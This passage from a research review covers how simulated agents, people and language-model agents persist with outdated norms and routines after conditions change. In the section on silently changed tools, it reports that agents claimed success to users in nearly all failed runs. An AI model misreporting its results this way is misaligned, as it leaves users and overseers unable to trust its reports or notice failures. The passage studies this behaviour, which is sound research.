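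Each vehicle updates its estimates with the same formula as the simple learner, at a rate of 0.2. Vehicles also pass their estimates on to newcomers travelling in the same direction. Newcomers therefore don't have to learn by collision, but they may adopt a norm that formed under conditions they never experienced.

In a traffic simulation by Mashayekhi and colleagues, the north–south road at first carried 30 percent more traffic than the east–west road. After about 25,000 clock ticks, the vehicles had settled on a norm that east–west traffic stops. The researchers reversed the traffic volumes after tick 44,000, and by about tick 50,000 the norm had reversed too. This took about 6,000 ticks, roughly a quarter as long as the first norm took to form.

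The researchers suggest that the vehicles adapted faster because they had already developed a notion of norms. The layout of the crossroads partly supports this. The two roads are interchangeable, so vehicles with no experience should also have needed about 25,000 ticks to learn the new norm. Vehicles that had learned the opposite norm evidently learned it faster than that. But the first norm may also have taken longer to learn because inexperienced vehicles choose at random so often. The probability of a random choice starts at 1 and falls below one half only after a vehicle has met the same situation 14 times.

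The learning rate alone cannot explain why the reversal took as long as it did. At a rate of 0.2, an estimate moves more than halfway to a new value in four updates. Vehicles do not meet a conflict on every tick, so those updates are spread over more than four ticks. The two roads also have to change together, because an east–west vehicle that starts to go while north–south vehicles are still going causes a collision.

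Cha differs from EMIL-I-A in two ways that should shorten the lag. Its agents update the value of the norm every time they apply it, so they have no routine to interrupt. The change also hurts the agents that comply, because vehicles on the busier road wait longer when they must stop. In addition, the vehicles do not sanction one another, so the old norm is not maintained by the kind of enforcement that *A Theory of Appropriateness* describes. The fast reversal shows how agents can adapt under these favourable conditions, but it is little evidence about norms that agents follow automatically or defend with sanctions.

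Mashayekhi and colleagues also tried to make vehicles respond to harm to others. Under the first norm, a north–south vehicle had no incentive of its own to account for how long others waited, so the researchers added what they call guilt. When another vehicle's accumulated cost exceeds a vehicle's own by more than 4, the vehicle takes half of the amount above 4 and subtracts it from the value it places on going first. If the other vehicle's cost is 10 and its own is 2, the difference is 8, so it subtracts 2. After enough such encounters, it yields.

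The researchers switched this guilt mechanism on at tick 40,000, and by about tick 51,000 the vehicles had learned to yield in such cases. The number of vehicles that suffered the longest delay, six ticks, fell from 650 to 425. The vehicles therefore took about 11,000 ticks to adapt to harm to others, and without guilt they would never have done so. But guilt works only if each vehicle knows how much harm the others suffer, which the researchers assumed.

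### Learning from what others get away with

Language models can read a description of a norm and reason about it, so they might notice a misfit sooner than agents that only update numbers. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models learn unfamiliar norms. A model controls a newcomer in a simulated place such as a café or a clothing shop, where six to ten agents follow a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm, which might, for example, forbid a particular exit. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red cross that everyone can see. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm while pursuing its own task, and at each step it writes down its current hypothesis about the norm.

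The best model, Claude Opus 5, later completed its task without a violation in 55.3 percent of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0 percent, but this rose to 90.7 percent when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, even though the models kept breaking the norm and seeing the consequences.

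In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that agents must keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It held this belief from step 40 to step 96, while other agents made 173 moves that contradicted it without being penalized. It revised the belief only when it received a penalty itself. Across the tests, the models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after they watched others comply.

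The set-up may have contributed to this, because the models kept a permanent record of violations but could see only the last ten steps of ordinary behaviour. Most of the 173 moves were therefore no longer visible by step 96, though at about three such moves per step, the models could still see some 30 at any time. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on related tasks, its success rate on new norms rose from 0 to as much as 13.7 percent, but it still almost never revised a belief after watching others.

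The 56 steps are not strictly an adaptation lag, because NormGym keeps each norm fixed for the whole episode and GPT-5.6 Sol's belief was wrong from the start. But they suggest that a lag could arise when a community drops a prohibition. An agent that keeps obeying it will never receive a penalty for its needless caution. Its only evidence of the change is that others now do the forbidden thing and nobody objects, and these models made very little use of such evidence. Despite its inertia, EMIL-I-A does lower a norm's salience when it sees a violation go unpunished.

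## Do human habits outlast their usefulness in the same way?

The agents in these simulations stop deliberating because their designers programmed them to, but psychologists have to find out by experiment when a person is acting by routine. In the standard test, called outcome devaluation, the experimenter trains a person or an animal to do something for a reward, makes the reward worthless, and watches whether the action continues. Psychologists call the action a habit if it continues and goal-directed if it stops, because a goal-directed action depends on what the individual currently wants and expects to get.

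The test comes from research on rats. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then put them off the pellets by pairing the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. In such experiments, moderately trained rats press less once the food has lost its appeal, but extensively trained rats keep pressing, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018).

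The lever delivers no food during the test, because a rat that tasted the pellets could learn from them that pressing was no longer worthwhile. The rat can therefore hold back only if it knows that the lever produces pellets and that it no longer wants them. The simple learner described earlier, which keeps a running estimate of what each action yields, would fail this test after any amount of training, because spoiling the pellets away from the lever doesn't change its estimate for pressing.

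### Three days of pressing for snacks

*A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) was the first paper to report that longer training had the same effect on people. In a brain scanner, 32 volunteers pressed keys when abstract patterns appeared on a screen. Pressing could earn M&Ms for one pattern and corn chips for another. Each second there was a one in ten chance that a reward would become available, and the next press collected it, so pressing faster earned little extra. Animals form habits sooner on this kind of schedule than when the reward depends on the number of presses.

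Half the volunteers trained for 16 minutes on one day and the other half for 96 minutes over three days. Everyone then ate one of the two snacks until it was no longer pleasant, and returned to the scanner for a three-minute test without rewards. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had filled up on. The three-day group kept pressing for it about as much as for the other snack.

For several years this was the only experiment to show that extra training makes human behaviour less sensitive to its outcome. De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the effect five times between 2011 and 2016:

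| People | What they learned to do | Amount of training compared | How the action became pointless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 2 or 33 trials per cue | The researchers disconnected one electrode |
| 72 | Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | They removed one earpiece |
| 43 | Press a key to win coins | 32 or 160 trials per cue | They announced that some coins now cost points |
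| 64 | Press a key for M&Ms or corn chips | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | Participants ate their fill of one snack |
| 51 | Press a key for M&Ms or popcorn | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | Participants ate their fill of one snack |

Participants adjusted well. In the shock experiment, they cut their responses to the cue for the disconnected electrode by 74 percent and their responses to the other cue by only 2 percent. The figures for the noise experiment were similar. None of the five experiments found that people with the most training adjusted less than people with the least. The noise experiment showed a hint of this effect at 48 trials per cue, but not at 96.

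The two snack experiments copied Tricomi and colleagues' procedure closely, with two differences that might matter. De Wit and colleagues reminded people every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more food, whereas the original volunteers heard this only on the first day. They also tested people outside the scanner, which is noisy and perhaps stressful, and stress makes people adjust less well. Participants in all five experiments made some responses for worthless outcomes, particularly in the snack experiments. De Wit and colleagues accept that this could be habit and that more training might have strengthened it.

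### Persistence that is not habit

Later work has weakened the case further. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) reviews two more attempts to repeat the snack experiment, one at several sites and the other inside a scanner. Both failed, and since one used a scanner, the lack of one is unlikely to explain the other failures. But in both, most participants kept pressing for the snack they had filled up on, however long they had trained. The teams concluded that the task creates habits so effectively that one day of training is enough.

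Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it on the spot and might have wanted to save it for later. Some may have stopped eating early because they felt watched or wanted to leave. To remove these motives, the researchers ran the task with 107 students and replaced the food with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money. After one or three days of training, they told the students that one of the two would now reduce their earnings.

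Training length again made no difference, and this time most students pressed less for the prize that had turned bad. Those who didn't had often misunderstood the announcement. The researchers then reexamined the data from the two earlier attempts and found that people were more likely to keep pressing if eating the snack had done little to put them off it.

An outside observer can mistake a deliberate choice for routine compliance. A volunteer who keeps pressing because she wants some M&Ms for the journey home is sensibly weighing the effort against the reward, and the experimenter has misjudged how much she wants the sweets. An observer who considers a norm obsolete can make the same mistake about people who still benefit from following it.

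A second test, contingency degradation, more closely resembles a norm that has turned harmful. The reward keeps its value, but the action that used to produce it now prevents it. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report that this test fails to detect habit induction in humans.

Unlike these failures, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reported a positive result, using a game on people's phones instead of training in a laboratory. Longer training made players less sensitive to the loss of a reward. However, the most engaged players, who got more practice and more rewards, were more likely to adjust to the loss. Repetition may well build habits in everyday conditions, but something about how people engage with a task can outweigh its effect.

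### Old responses return under time pressure

Hardwick and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, proposed that people form habits in the laboratory but usually correct them before acting. They taught 22 people which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar symbols and gave them 4,000 practice trials over four days. Then they swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. With no time limit, people mastered the new pairs in about 44 trials, compared with about 40 when they had barely practised the old pairs. By this measure, four days of practice had not produced a habit.

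The researchers then controlled how long people had to prepare. Participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared between 0 and 1.2 seconds before that tone. With less than about 0.3 seconds, people could only guess. With 0.3 to 0.6 seconds they often pressed the old key for a swapped symbol, and with more time they usually pressed the new one. People who had barely practised the old pairs did not relapse in this way. In the first 0.3 seconds in which people could respond accurately, four days of practice raised the share of old responses by 25 percentage points.

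Hardwick and colleagues explain this with a model in which the symbol sets off two processes at once. The habitual response is ready first, and the correct one replaces it slightly later. The person makes whichever response is ready when they have to act. Suppose the old response is ready after 0.35 seconds and the new one after 0.5. Someone who has to act at 0.4 seconds presses the old key, and someone who can wait until 0.6 presses the new one, although both have the same habit.

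In a second experiment, 14 people practised for 20 days and 20,000 trials. Old responses were even more common under time pressure. These people also took longer, about 76 trials, to learn the new pairs without time pressure. The researchers think this was because they kept responding at the speed that had worked well in practice.

This could have explained the failures of outcome devaluation, since most of those experiments gave people time to think. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, tested the idea by giving two groups the same six days of training and then different tests. Participants learned to answer pictures of four coloured buildings with either a telephone or a bicycle. For 28 participants, two of the buildings then required the opposite response. For the other 29, one of the two rewards lost its value, and they had to stop responding to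 the buildings that led to it. Both groups had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare.

The first group behaved as Hardwick and colleagues would predict. With under half a second, they were right on 64 percent of trials for the changed buildings and 89 percent for the unchanged ones, and the gap narrowed with more time. The second group held back on about 83 percent of the trials where they should have, even with under half a second, and more time did not improve this. People in a hurry also missed more of the responses they should have made. After adjusting for that, Rafei and colleagues found that slips became rarer with more time, but the improvement was much smaller than in the first group.

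Replacing one response with another therefore seems to leave more room for relapse than stopping a response altogether. If that holds outside the laboratory, a driver in a country that has just changed sides of the road is more likely to slip back than a clerk who no longer has to file a weekly report. The clerk may also slip back if the duty is old enough. Rafei and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did struggle to withhold well-learned responses under time pressure, but only when the responses relied on associations they had learned before the experiment, such as A with 1 and B with 2. Six days of training is short compared with the time people have had to learn such associations.

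Forgetting may also have contributed to the second group's few slips. Between the first session and the last, participants' knowledge of which building led to which reward fell from 93 to 79 percent. Those who remembered less tended to slip more, although the link was weak. People who have forgotten what an action is for cannot tell when it no longer serves that purpose, so they will keep doing it whether or not it is a habit.

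Weak control can also make an action persist after it stops being useful. In earlier work with the shock task, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder performed as well as other people after three trials per cue. After 30 more, they responded more often than the others to a shock that could no longer reach them. De Wit and colleagues suggest that both groups may have formed the same habit and that only the patients had trouble overriding it. Persistence alone is therefore not a measure of a habit's strength, because it depends just as much on how well the person can interrupt the action.

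### Places and plans

Everyday habits have had far longer to form than anything in these experiments. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, with a range of 18 to 254. They also describe a field experiment that Neal and colleagues published in 2011. Among people eating stale popcorn in a cinema, those with a stronger habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more. In a meeting room, the strength of the habit made no difference to how much people ate.

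The popcorn was equally stale in both rooms, so the habit depended on the surroundings and very little on the quality of the food. The action continued after the reward had gone bad, which is close to what the devaluation test is designed to detect. The main weakness is that people reported the strength of their own habits, and they may be poor judges of something they do without thinking. The researchers also didn't assign the habits, so people who eat popcorn at every film may differ from others in more than habit.

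If cues trigger habits, attaching a new response to the old cue might displace them. Psychologists have tried this with if-then plans, such as "if I see this symbol, I will press the left key". *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* reports that such plans disrupted a response people had practised for five days, but failed to break smoking habits. In another experiment, a plan tied to the cue prevented more slips than a plan tied to the outcome, such as "I will not press for that reward". De Wit and colleagues added a planning technique to their coin experiment, but it made no difference.

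The plans resemble the stricter version of EMIL-I-A, in which an agent abandons a routine only when a stronger norm for the same situation is available. People can stop without a substitute, as the disconnected-electrode experiment showed. A substitute may still help when the old response is strong, though the smoking result suggests it isn't always enough.

### Cooperation carried into the wrong game

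Pressing a key for sweets is a habit but not a norm, because nobody expects others to do it or disapproves when they stop. In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Peysakhovich and Rand studied behaviour closer to a norm. They asked whether people who learn to cooperate where it benefits them keep cooperating where it doesn't.

They had 96 people play about 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a succession of partners. Two cooperating players earned 4 each and two refusing players 1 each. The researchers then varied how long a game with the same partner lasted and how much a player could gain by refusing while the partner cooperated:

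| | Setting that rewards cooperation | Setting that rewards refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of another round with the same partner | 7 in 8 | 1 in 8 |
| Payoff for refusing a partner who cooperates | 5 | 6 |
| Immediate gain from refusing | 1 | 2 |
| Expected later loss if the partner then always refuses | 21 | About 0.4 |

The last row follows from the first. After any given round, a pair in the first setting could expect to play seven more on average, and a player whose partner had stopped cooperating would earn 3 less in each of them. A pair in the second setting could expect an average of only a seventh of a round more. Most people therefore learned to cooperate in the first setting and to refuse in the second.

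Everyone then played several games, each played once with an anonymous partner. In the dictator game, a player receives 100 units and decides how many to give to someone who cannot respond. People from the cooperative setting gave away 22.7 percent on average, and people from the other setting gave 9.5 percent. In a trust game, people from the cooperative setting returned 33.7 percent of the money a partner had entrusted to them, while those from the other setting returned 22.1 percent. The researchers had adjusted the starting sums so that the cooperative group did not enter these games with more money.

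The generous players might have been repaying the kindness they had received earlier, or assuming that everyone in the room was kind. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore repeated the dictator game online with 237 Americans, who knew the recipients had not played in the earlier rounds. The gap remained, at 27.4 versus 16.5 percent.

In a further experiment with 122 people, those from the cooperative setting were also more willing to spend their own money to punish selfishness towards a third person. In the simulations of the previous section, sanctions kept a norm's salience high. If people stay ready to punish in a setting where a norm is no longer useful, they may help to sustain it there too.

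Peysakhovich and Rand think the earlier rounds reshaped people's intuitive responses. To check, they gave participants three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. The carry-over was clear among the 65 people who got at least one puzzle wrong, and much weaker, if it existed at all, among the 31 who solved all three. That fits the idea that deliberation can override a habit of cooperating, although people who are good at puzzles may differ in other ways. Some direct attempts to make people rely on intuition, by hurrying or distracting them, made them more generous, while others had no effect.

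It is less clear that the cooperative group was making a mistake. People who give money to a stranger lose income, but they may value giving, and Peysakhovich and Rand argue that the earlier rounds changed what participants saw as appropriate. If so, participants internalized the norm, whether or not they also complied automatically. Peysakhovich and Rand also compared the two settings only with each other, so the gap could arise because the cooperative group became more generous, the other group became less generous, or both.

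The experiment also does not measure how long people take to adapt. The single games came straight after the training, and players did not learn the results of one before playing the next. Like a rat at a lever that delivers no pellets, they could not find out from experience that the situation had changed. Their behaviour shows that a norm can carry over into a setting where it does not pay, but they might have dropped it after a few rounds of seeing the consequences.

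### Where people differ from the modelled agents

People and modelled agents both come to respond to a cue without first working out what the response is worth. But an EMIL-I-A agent in a routine does not calculate, however much time it has. In Hardwick and colleagues' experiments, people seem to have started working out the right response as soon as they saw the symbol, and a few tenths of a second were usually enough for it to override the habitual one.

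The people also kept the old response after they had learned the new one. An EMIL-I-A agent that gives up a routine no longer has it until it meets the conditions for forming one again, but a person who stops following a norm when they have time to think can still fall back on it when rushed. A single adaptation lag therefore describes the agents better than it describes people.

People also change their behaviour in response to information alone. Participants who learned that an electrode was disconnected did so before they had any experience of the new situation. EMIL-I-A has no cue for being told that a norm no longer serves a purpose, which is one reason its agents can take thousands of steps to adapt.

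The models also simplify how a routine forms. The existing experiments offer little support for a fixed count, such as the ten identical decisions that form a routine in EMIL-I-A. In the snack experiments, five times as many presses made no measurable difference, and everyday habits took from weeks to months to form. Habits also depend on place, as the popcorn experiment showed, but in EMIL-I-A salience stays the same wherever the agent goes.

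The simple learner is not a good model of people either. Researchers can estimate from a person's choices how much they rely on running averages of past reward and how much they plan ahead. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, linked planning to greater sensitivity when a reward loses its value. De Wit and colleagues report that relying on running averages, which ought to produce habits, did not predict who would persist, and in the phone game it was associated with adjusting well. The lags calculated earlier from a learning rate therefore apply to a program that learns this way, but they don't estimate how long a person would take to adjust.

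Epstein's shrinking radius is harder to compare, because these experiments recorded what people did but not how much they looked around first. His agents follow a written rule, so we can work out from it when they will look further, as we can for every modelled routine so far. For people, and for language-model agents that keep repeating an old tool call, only tests can show what will interrupt the routine.

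## Do language-model agents keep to a routine after a silent change?

Language-model agents often repeat what worked before, even after it has stopped working. The model may copy an example of the old behaviour from the current conversation, follow a stored note that describes it, or have learned it in training. The operator can start a new conversation or edit the note, but removing a habit learned in training usually requires retraining the model.

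Most tests of these routines involve software tools, not social norms. The agent learns a convention, such as the name of a field in a calendar program, which the researchers then change. No other agent expects it to follow the convention or disapproves when it doesn't, so the tests concern only thoughtlessness in a single agent.

### Repeating a call that used to work

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) changed a tool just after an agent had used it successfully. The agents used a simple calendar, task list and mail program. In one test, the agent scheduled a meeting and listed the participants in the field "attendees". The researchers then renamed the field "guests" without announcing it and asked for another meeting. The new name appeared in the tool's definition, which the agent receives along with the request. Many agents wrote "attendees" anyway, and the calendar ignored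 the unknown field and saved a meeting with no participants.

Other changes affected what a number meant. For example, priority 1 might be the highest in one version of the task list and the lowest in the other. Some agents had no earlier task, some had done one on the current version, and some had done one on the other version. Each change was tested in both directions, so the results do not depend on one version being easier.

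| What the agent could find out | Success without experience | With valid experience | With outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete documentation: range of a number, but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete documentation, the only source for field names and values | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete documentation, and the tool's definition lists the current fields or values | 100% | 100% | 49% |
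| Complete documentation, the only source for a number's meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |

When the documentation was incomplete, agents without experience had to guess, and their guesses were often right because they matched common practice. Agents with outdated experience all began with the old meaning, which was reasonable because the user had explained it during the earlier task and nothing suggested that it had changed. Their only mistake was not checking what the program had saved. Better evidence of thoughtlessness comes from the tests in which the current definition listed the new fields or values, where 69 percent of first attempts still used the old ones.

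Experienced agents had largely stopped searching the documentation. When it was complete, at most 6 percent of them searched it before making a change. When the documentation was the only source for field names, every agent without experience searched it. Agents with valid experience skipped the search just as often as those with outdated experience, and neither group's written reasoning gave any sign that they could tell whether their experience was still valid. One agent noticed that a field had disappeared from the definition and used it anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

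Users would rarely have learned of the problem. Agents reported success to the user in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation and in 405 of 438 with incomplete documentation.

More practice made the agents less successful, unlike in the snack experiments with people. Agents with outdated experience succeeded 46 percent of the time after one earlier task in the conversation, 33 percent after three and 26 percent after ten. But experienced agents always succeeded when the mail program switched its default between replying to the sender and replying to everyone, because they habitually specified the recipients.

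The study comprised 12,624 runs, and its averages combine very different results from six models. With incomplete documentation and outdated experience, Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded in 93 percent of runs and GLM-5.3-Flash in 40 percent. The other four, Muse-Glimmer-30B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 and Inkling, succeeded in 2 percent or less. Qwen3.8-Flash started with the old meaning like the rest, but it checked its work better, reading back the saved result every time and usually correcting it.

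### Getting an agent to check again

Xu and colleagues tried several remedies on agents with one outdated task in the conversation:

| Remedy | Success with complete documentation | Success with incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Version number and notice that the service has changed | 50% | Not tested |
| Standing instruction to read the documentation first | 29% | Not tested |
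| The same instruction next to the new request | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to check the saved result and correct it | 91% | 69% |
| Program shows the saved result after every change | 79% | Not tested |

The standing instruction in the system prompt, the text that precedes the whole conversation, backfired. Agents obeyed it in 98 percent of the earlier tasks but in only 4 percent of the final ones. Reading the old documentation may have made them more confident. One agent considered searching again but decided that it already knew the format from its previous search.

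Putting the same words next to the new request made every agent search, but this helped only if the documentation contained the answer. Checking the saved result worked whether or not the documentation was complete, but it took more calls to the model. Agents needed 6.5 calls per task instead of 2.9 with complete documentation, and 10.6 instead of 3.1 with incomplete documentation. Showing agents the result automatically took fewer calls, 4.6, but was less effective. In 59 of the 77 runs that still failed, the agent received a plainly wrong record and made no further change.

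Agents copied good procedures as readily as outdated ones. When the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step that checked the result, 84 percent of agents with outdated experience checked the final task too, and 88 percent succeeded. Experiments that give agents a tidy, invented history may therefore underestimate the problem. The result also suggests that a routine can be safe if it includes checking.

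The services in this study were small and artificial, and each change affected a single detail. Real updates often change several things at once and may produce error messages. The researchers set most of their predictions and methods in advance, but not those for the tests with incomplete documentation.

### When the old routine visibly fails

The calendar accepted bad requests without showing an error. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) instead tested whether agents adapt when they can see a failure. The design comes from a card-sorting test in psychology, in which the experimenter changes the sorting rule without telling the participant.

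Ye's agents coordinated meetings over 90 turns. They had three groups of tools that did the same job, but only one group worked at a time, and calls to the others returned a failure message. The working group changed after turn 15. After turn 40, Ye continued each run in three ways: the working group stayed the same, changed back to the first, or changed to the third, which had never worked. An agent completed a turn's task if it called at least one tool from the working group and any necessary supporting tools, and avoided forbidden ones, even if it also called tools from the failing groups.

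Ye also recorded how often an agent held a single routine, meaning that it called the same combination of groups throughout the stretch after a change. Each model had 16 runs:

| Model | Stretches with a single routine | Tasks completed, no change at turn 40 | Change back to the first group | Change to a new group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 94% | 75% | 66% |
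| MiMo-V2.5 | 66% | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 66% | 80% | 74% | 39% |

Every model did worse when the solution was new than when it was familiar. MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did almost as well when the first group returned as when nothing changed, so much of their difficulty was in finding a replacement. That search also caused most of the delay in the earlier example of a learner that rarely experiments. These agents received a failure message whenever they called the wrong group, yet after the change to a new group, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did not call the working group on 57 percent of turns.

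GPT-5.5 did best partly by hedging. After the change to a new group, it called all three groups on about half of its turns, so only a quarter of its calls went to the group that worked. Calling every group completes the task but wastes calls, and it would be dangerous if each call had a real effect, such as sending an invitation. A further change after turn 65 was harder for GPT-5.5. It completed 69 percent of tasks when that change made the new group work for the first time, following a return to the first group.

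Ye then told agents to reuse the tool that had most recently worked and to switch groups after a failure. Ye scored each agent by multiplying together the shares of its calls that went to the working group after each change, so an agent that sent half its calls there after each of two changes would score 0.25. The instruction raised GPT-5.5's average score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. It barely helped Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (0.25 to 0.32) or MiMo-V2.5 (0.13 to 0.15). After a change to a new group, MiMo-V2.5 left out the working group more often with the instruction than without it.

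The two models that responded also score higher on a general capability index than the other two, but four models are too few to establish a pattern. The instruction also suited this test unusually well because Ye's failing tools failed every time. One failure was therefore enough to identify a bad tool, but it would not be if good tools sometimes failed by chance.

### Old rules in notes and records

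Many agents keep notes between conversations. Xu and colleagues repeated their test with tasks that required information from the earlier conversation, such as who belonged to the user's "review panel".

| Where the agent kept its experience | Success with valid experience | With outdated experience |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | 100% | 47% |
| Memory file that the agent wrote | 99% | 72% |
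| The three most relevant entries from that file | 96% | 76% |
| A reusable script, plus a note | 91% | 61% |

Notes from the earlier task hurt performance less than the conversation itself did. Agents with notes searched the documentation in roughly a quarter to a third of runs, compared with 2 percent for agents with the earlier conversation in view. The researchers did not test why. Notes may give agents less of the procedure to copy, although 60 to 73 percent of the memory files recorded the outdated field or value. Labelling the memory file with the service version reduced the loss from 27 percentage points to 20, and placing the current documentation beside it reduced the loss to 10.

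An outdated record can lead a model to follow an old rule even after the user has explicitly changed it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes a test of seven models in five scenarios where a user openly withdrew or changed a rule. Models followed the old rule in 1 of 35 cases when they had only the conversation, and in 26 of 35 when the researchers inserted a summary that still listed the old rule as active. They never followed the old rule when the summary was corrected.

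A model may keep following a rule even when the rule is marked as withdrawn. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) ran conversations in which a user added, changed and withdrew formatting instructions, such as writing in capitals or staying under a word limit. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, followed withdrawn rules 13 percent of the time, and 15 percent when given an accurate list of the rules in force. When the list also included the withdrawn rules, under a heading with the instruction not to follow them, the figure rose to 38 percent.

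Deleting an outdated rule looks safer than leaving it in place. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) measured how removing rules from coding agents' instruction files affected compliance with those rules. Removing a rule that a newer one had replaced lowered compliance with the old rule by 58 percentage points, though this estimate comes from only 24 cases. Removing a duplicate lowered compliance by 12 points, presumably because the other copy remained.

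Agents that keep their own records of a system's rules may fail to remove rules that no longer apply. Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, had agents work out the hidden rules of a business program by changing the program's records and watching what followed. The researchers altered one rule, later added another, and finally switched off one that recalculated the total cost of an order line whenever its quantity changed. All three models, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen-3.6-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, corrected the altered rule in their own records and added the new one, but none removed the rule that had been switched off.

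The agents could have discovered that the rule was gone, because they had access to the program's list of active rules. But a removed rule only stops producing the expected result, without producing an unexpected one as an altered rule does. The test removed only one rule, and the agents might have stopped following a different one more easily. The result still resembles the one in NormGym, where models learned little from seeing others act freely without a penalty.

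People who run agents also let old rules accumulate. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, examined a personal collection of documents and scripts that AI agents edited every day. After each mistake that seemed likely to recur, the owner added a written rule or an automatic check. To test whether these were still needed, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated five past mistakes with and without the added rule or check. Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished four of the five tasks. In three of those four, it avoided the mistake even without the rule or check, and only an automatic check on outdated counts still made a difference.

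A rule can therefore become obsolete because the agent has improved, even if its surroundings haven't changed. Following most such rules only wastes a little effort. The evidence comes from one person's files, with three runs per condition, but the cause is likely to be common. The system prompted its owner to add a rule after a failure but had no automatic way to retire one after a long run of successes.

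Agents check old records less when they have fewer actions available for checking. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment by Nakayashiki in which agents inherited a memory containing an outdated restriction. Agents that could use two of their six actions for verification rarely checked the original source. With four verification actions available, they checked it in 88.7 percent of cases.

### Assumptions from training

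An agent can be rigid even in a new environment, because training has taught it what to expect. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such expectations in agents that type commands into a computer. Their system, AGNI, uses GPT-5.5 to solve a task and find an unstated assumption behind the solution, such as that the agent can save files in a certain folder. AGNI then makes the assumption false, for example by making the folder read-only. It keeps the new task only if the original solution fails and GPT-5.5 still succeeds at least once by adapting.

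The researchers gave the original and changed tasks to seven models: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi-2.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok-4.20 and Mistral-Large-3. Each attempt started fresh, so the agent had no old solution to copy.

| Task set | Pairs of tasks | Average success, original | Average success, changed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 |
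| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6% | 37.6% | 26.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56.2% | 39.8% | 16.5 |

Rigidity is only part of the reason for these drops, since a task may also be harder after the change. To separate the two effects, the researchers told agents in the first task set exactly what had changed, but not what to do about it. This recovered an average of 71.7 percent of the lost success, ranging from 59.2 to 82.1 percent across models. The rest of the loss reflects how hard the changed tasks are even for an agent that knows what is different.

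Disclosure helped much more here than the update notice did in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Singh and colleagues told agents what had changed, whereas Xu and colleagues told them only that the service had changed and referred them to the documentation, which the agents seldom opened.

Agents sometimes failed even though they had noticed the change. According to an automated analysis, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognized that something was different in about 80 percent of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5 percent of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1 percent. Models that adapted poorly were more likely to retry the approach that had just failed. However, GPT-5.5 had an advantage because the researchers had used it to select the tasks and discarded any it never solved.

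Training improved success on changed tasks, but it remained well below success on original ones. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding successful attempts. Practice on unmodified tasks alone raised its success from 36.3 to 56.9 percent on original tasks, but only from 7.1 to 11.1 percent on changed ones. When half of the practice tasks contained a change, it reached 59.8 percent on original tasks and 29.5 percent on changed ones. Also training it to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying raised these figures to 64.3 and 37.9 percent, which still left a gap of 26 points. On changed TB-Lite tasks, practice with changed tasks raised success only from 2.7 to 5.0 percent.

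Varshney and Yadav similarly found that a model could state that a rule no longer applied and follow it anyway. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to keep track of which rules were in force and to obey them. On familiar kinds of rule, it then listed the current and withdrawn rules correctly in 92 percent of turns. Yet it followed withdrawn rules 26 percent of the time, up from 11 percent before training. A short further round of training, mostly on pairs of answers in which one followed a withdrawn rule and the other ignored it, cut the figure to 4 percent.

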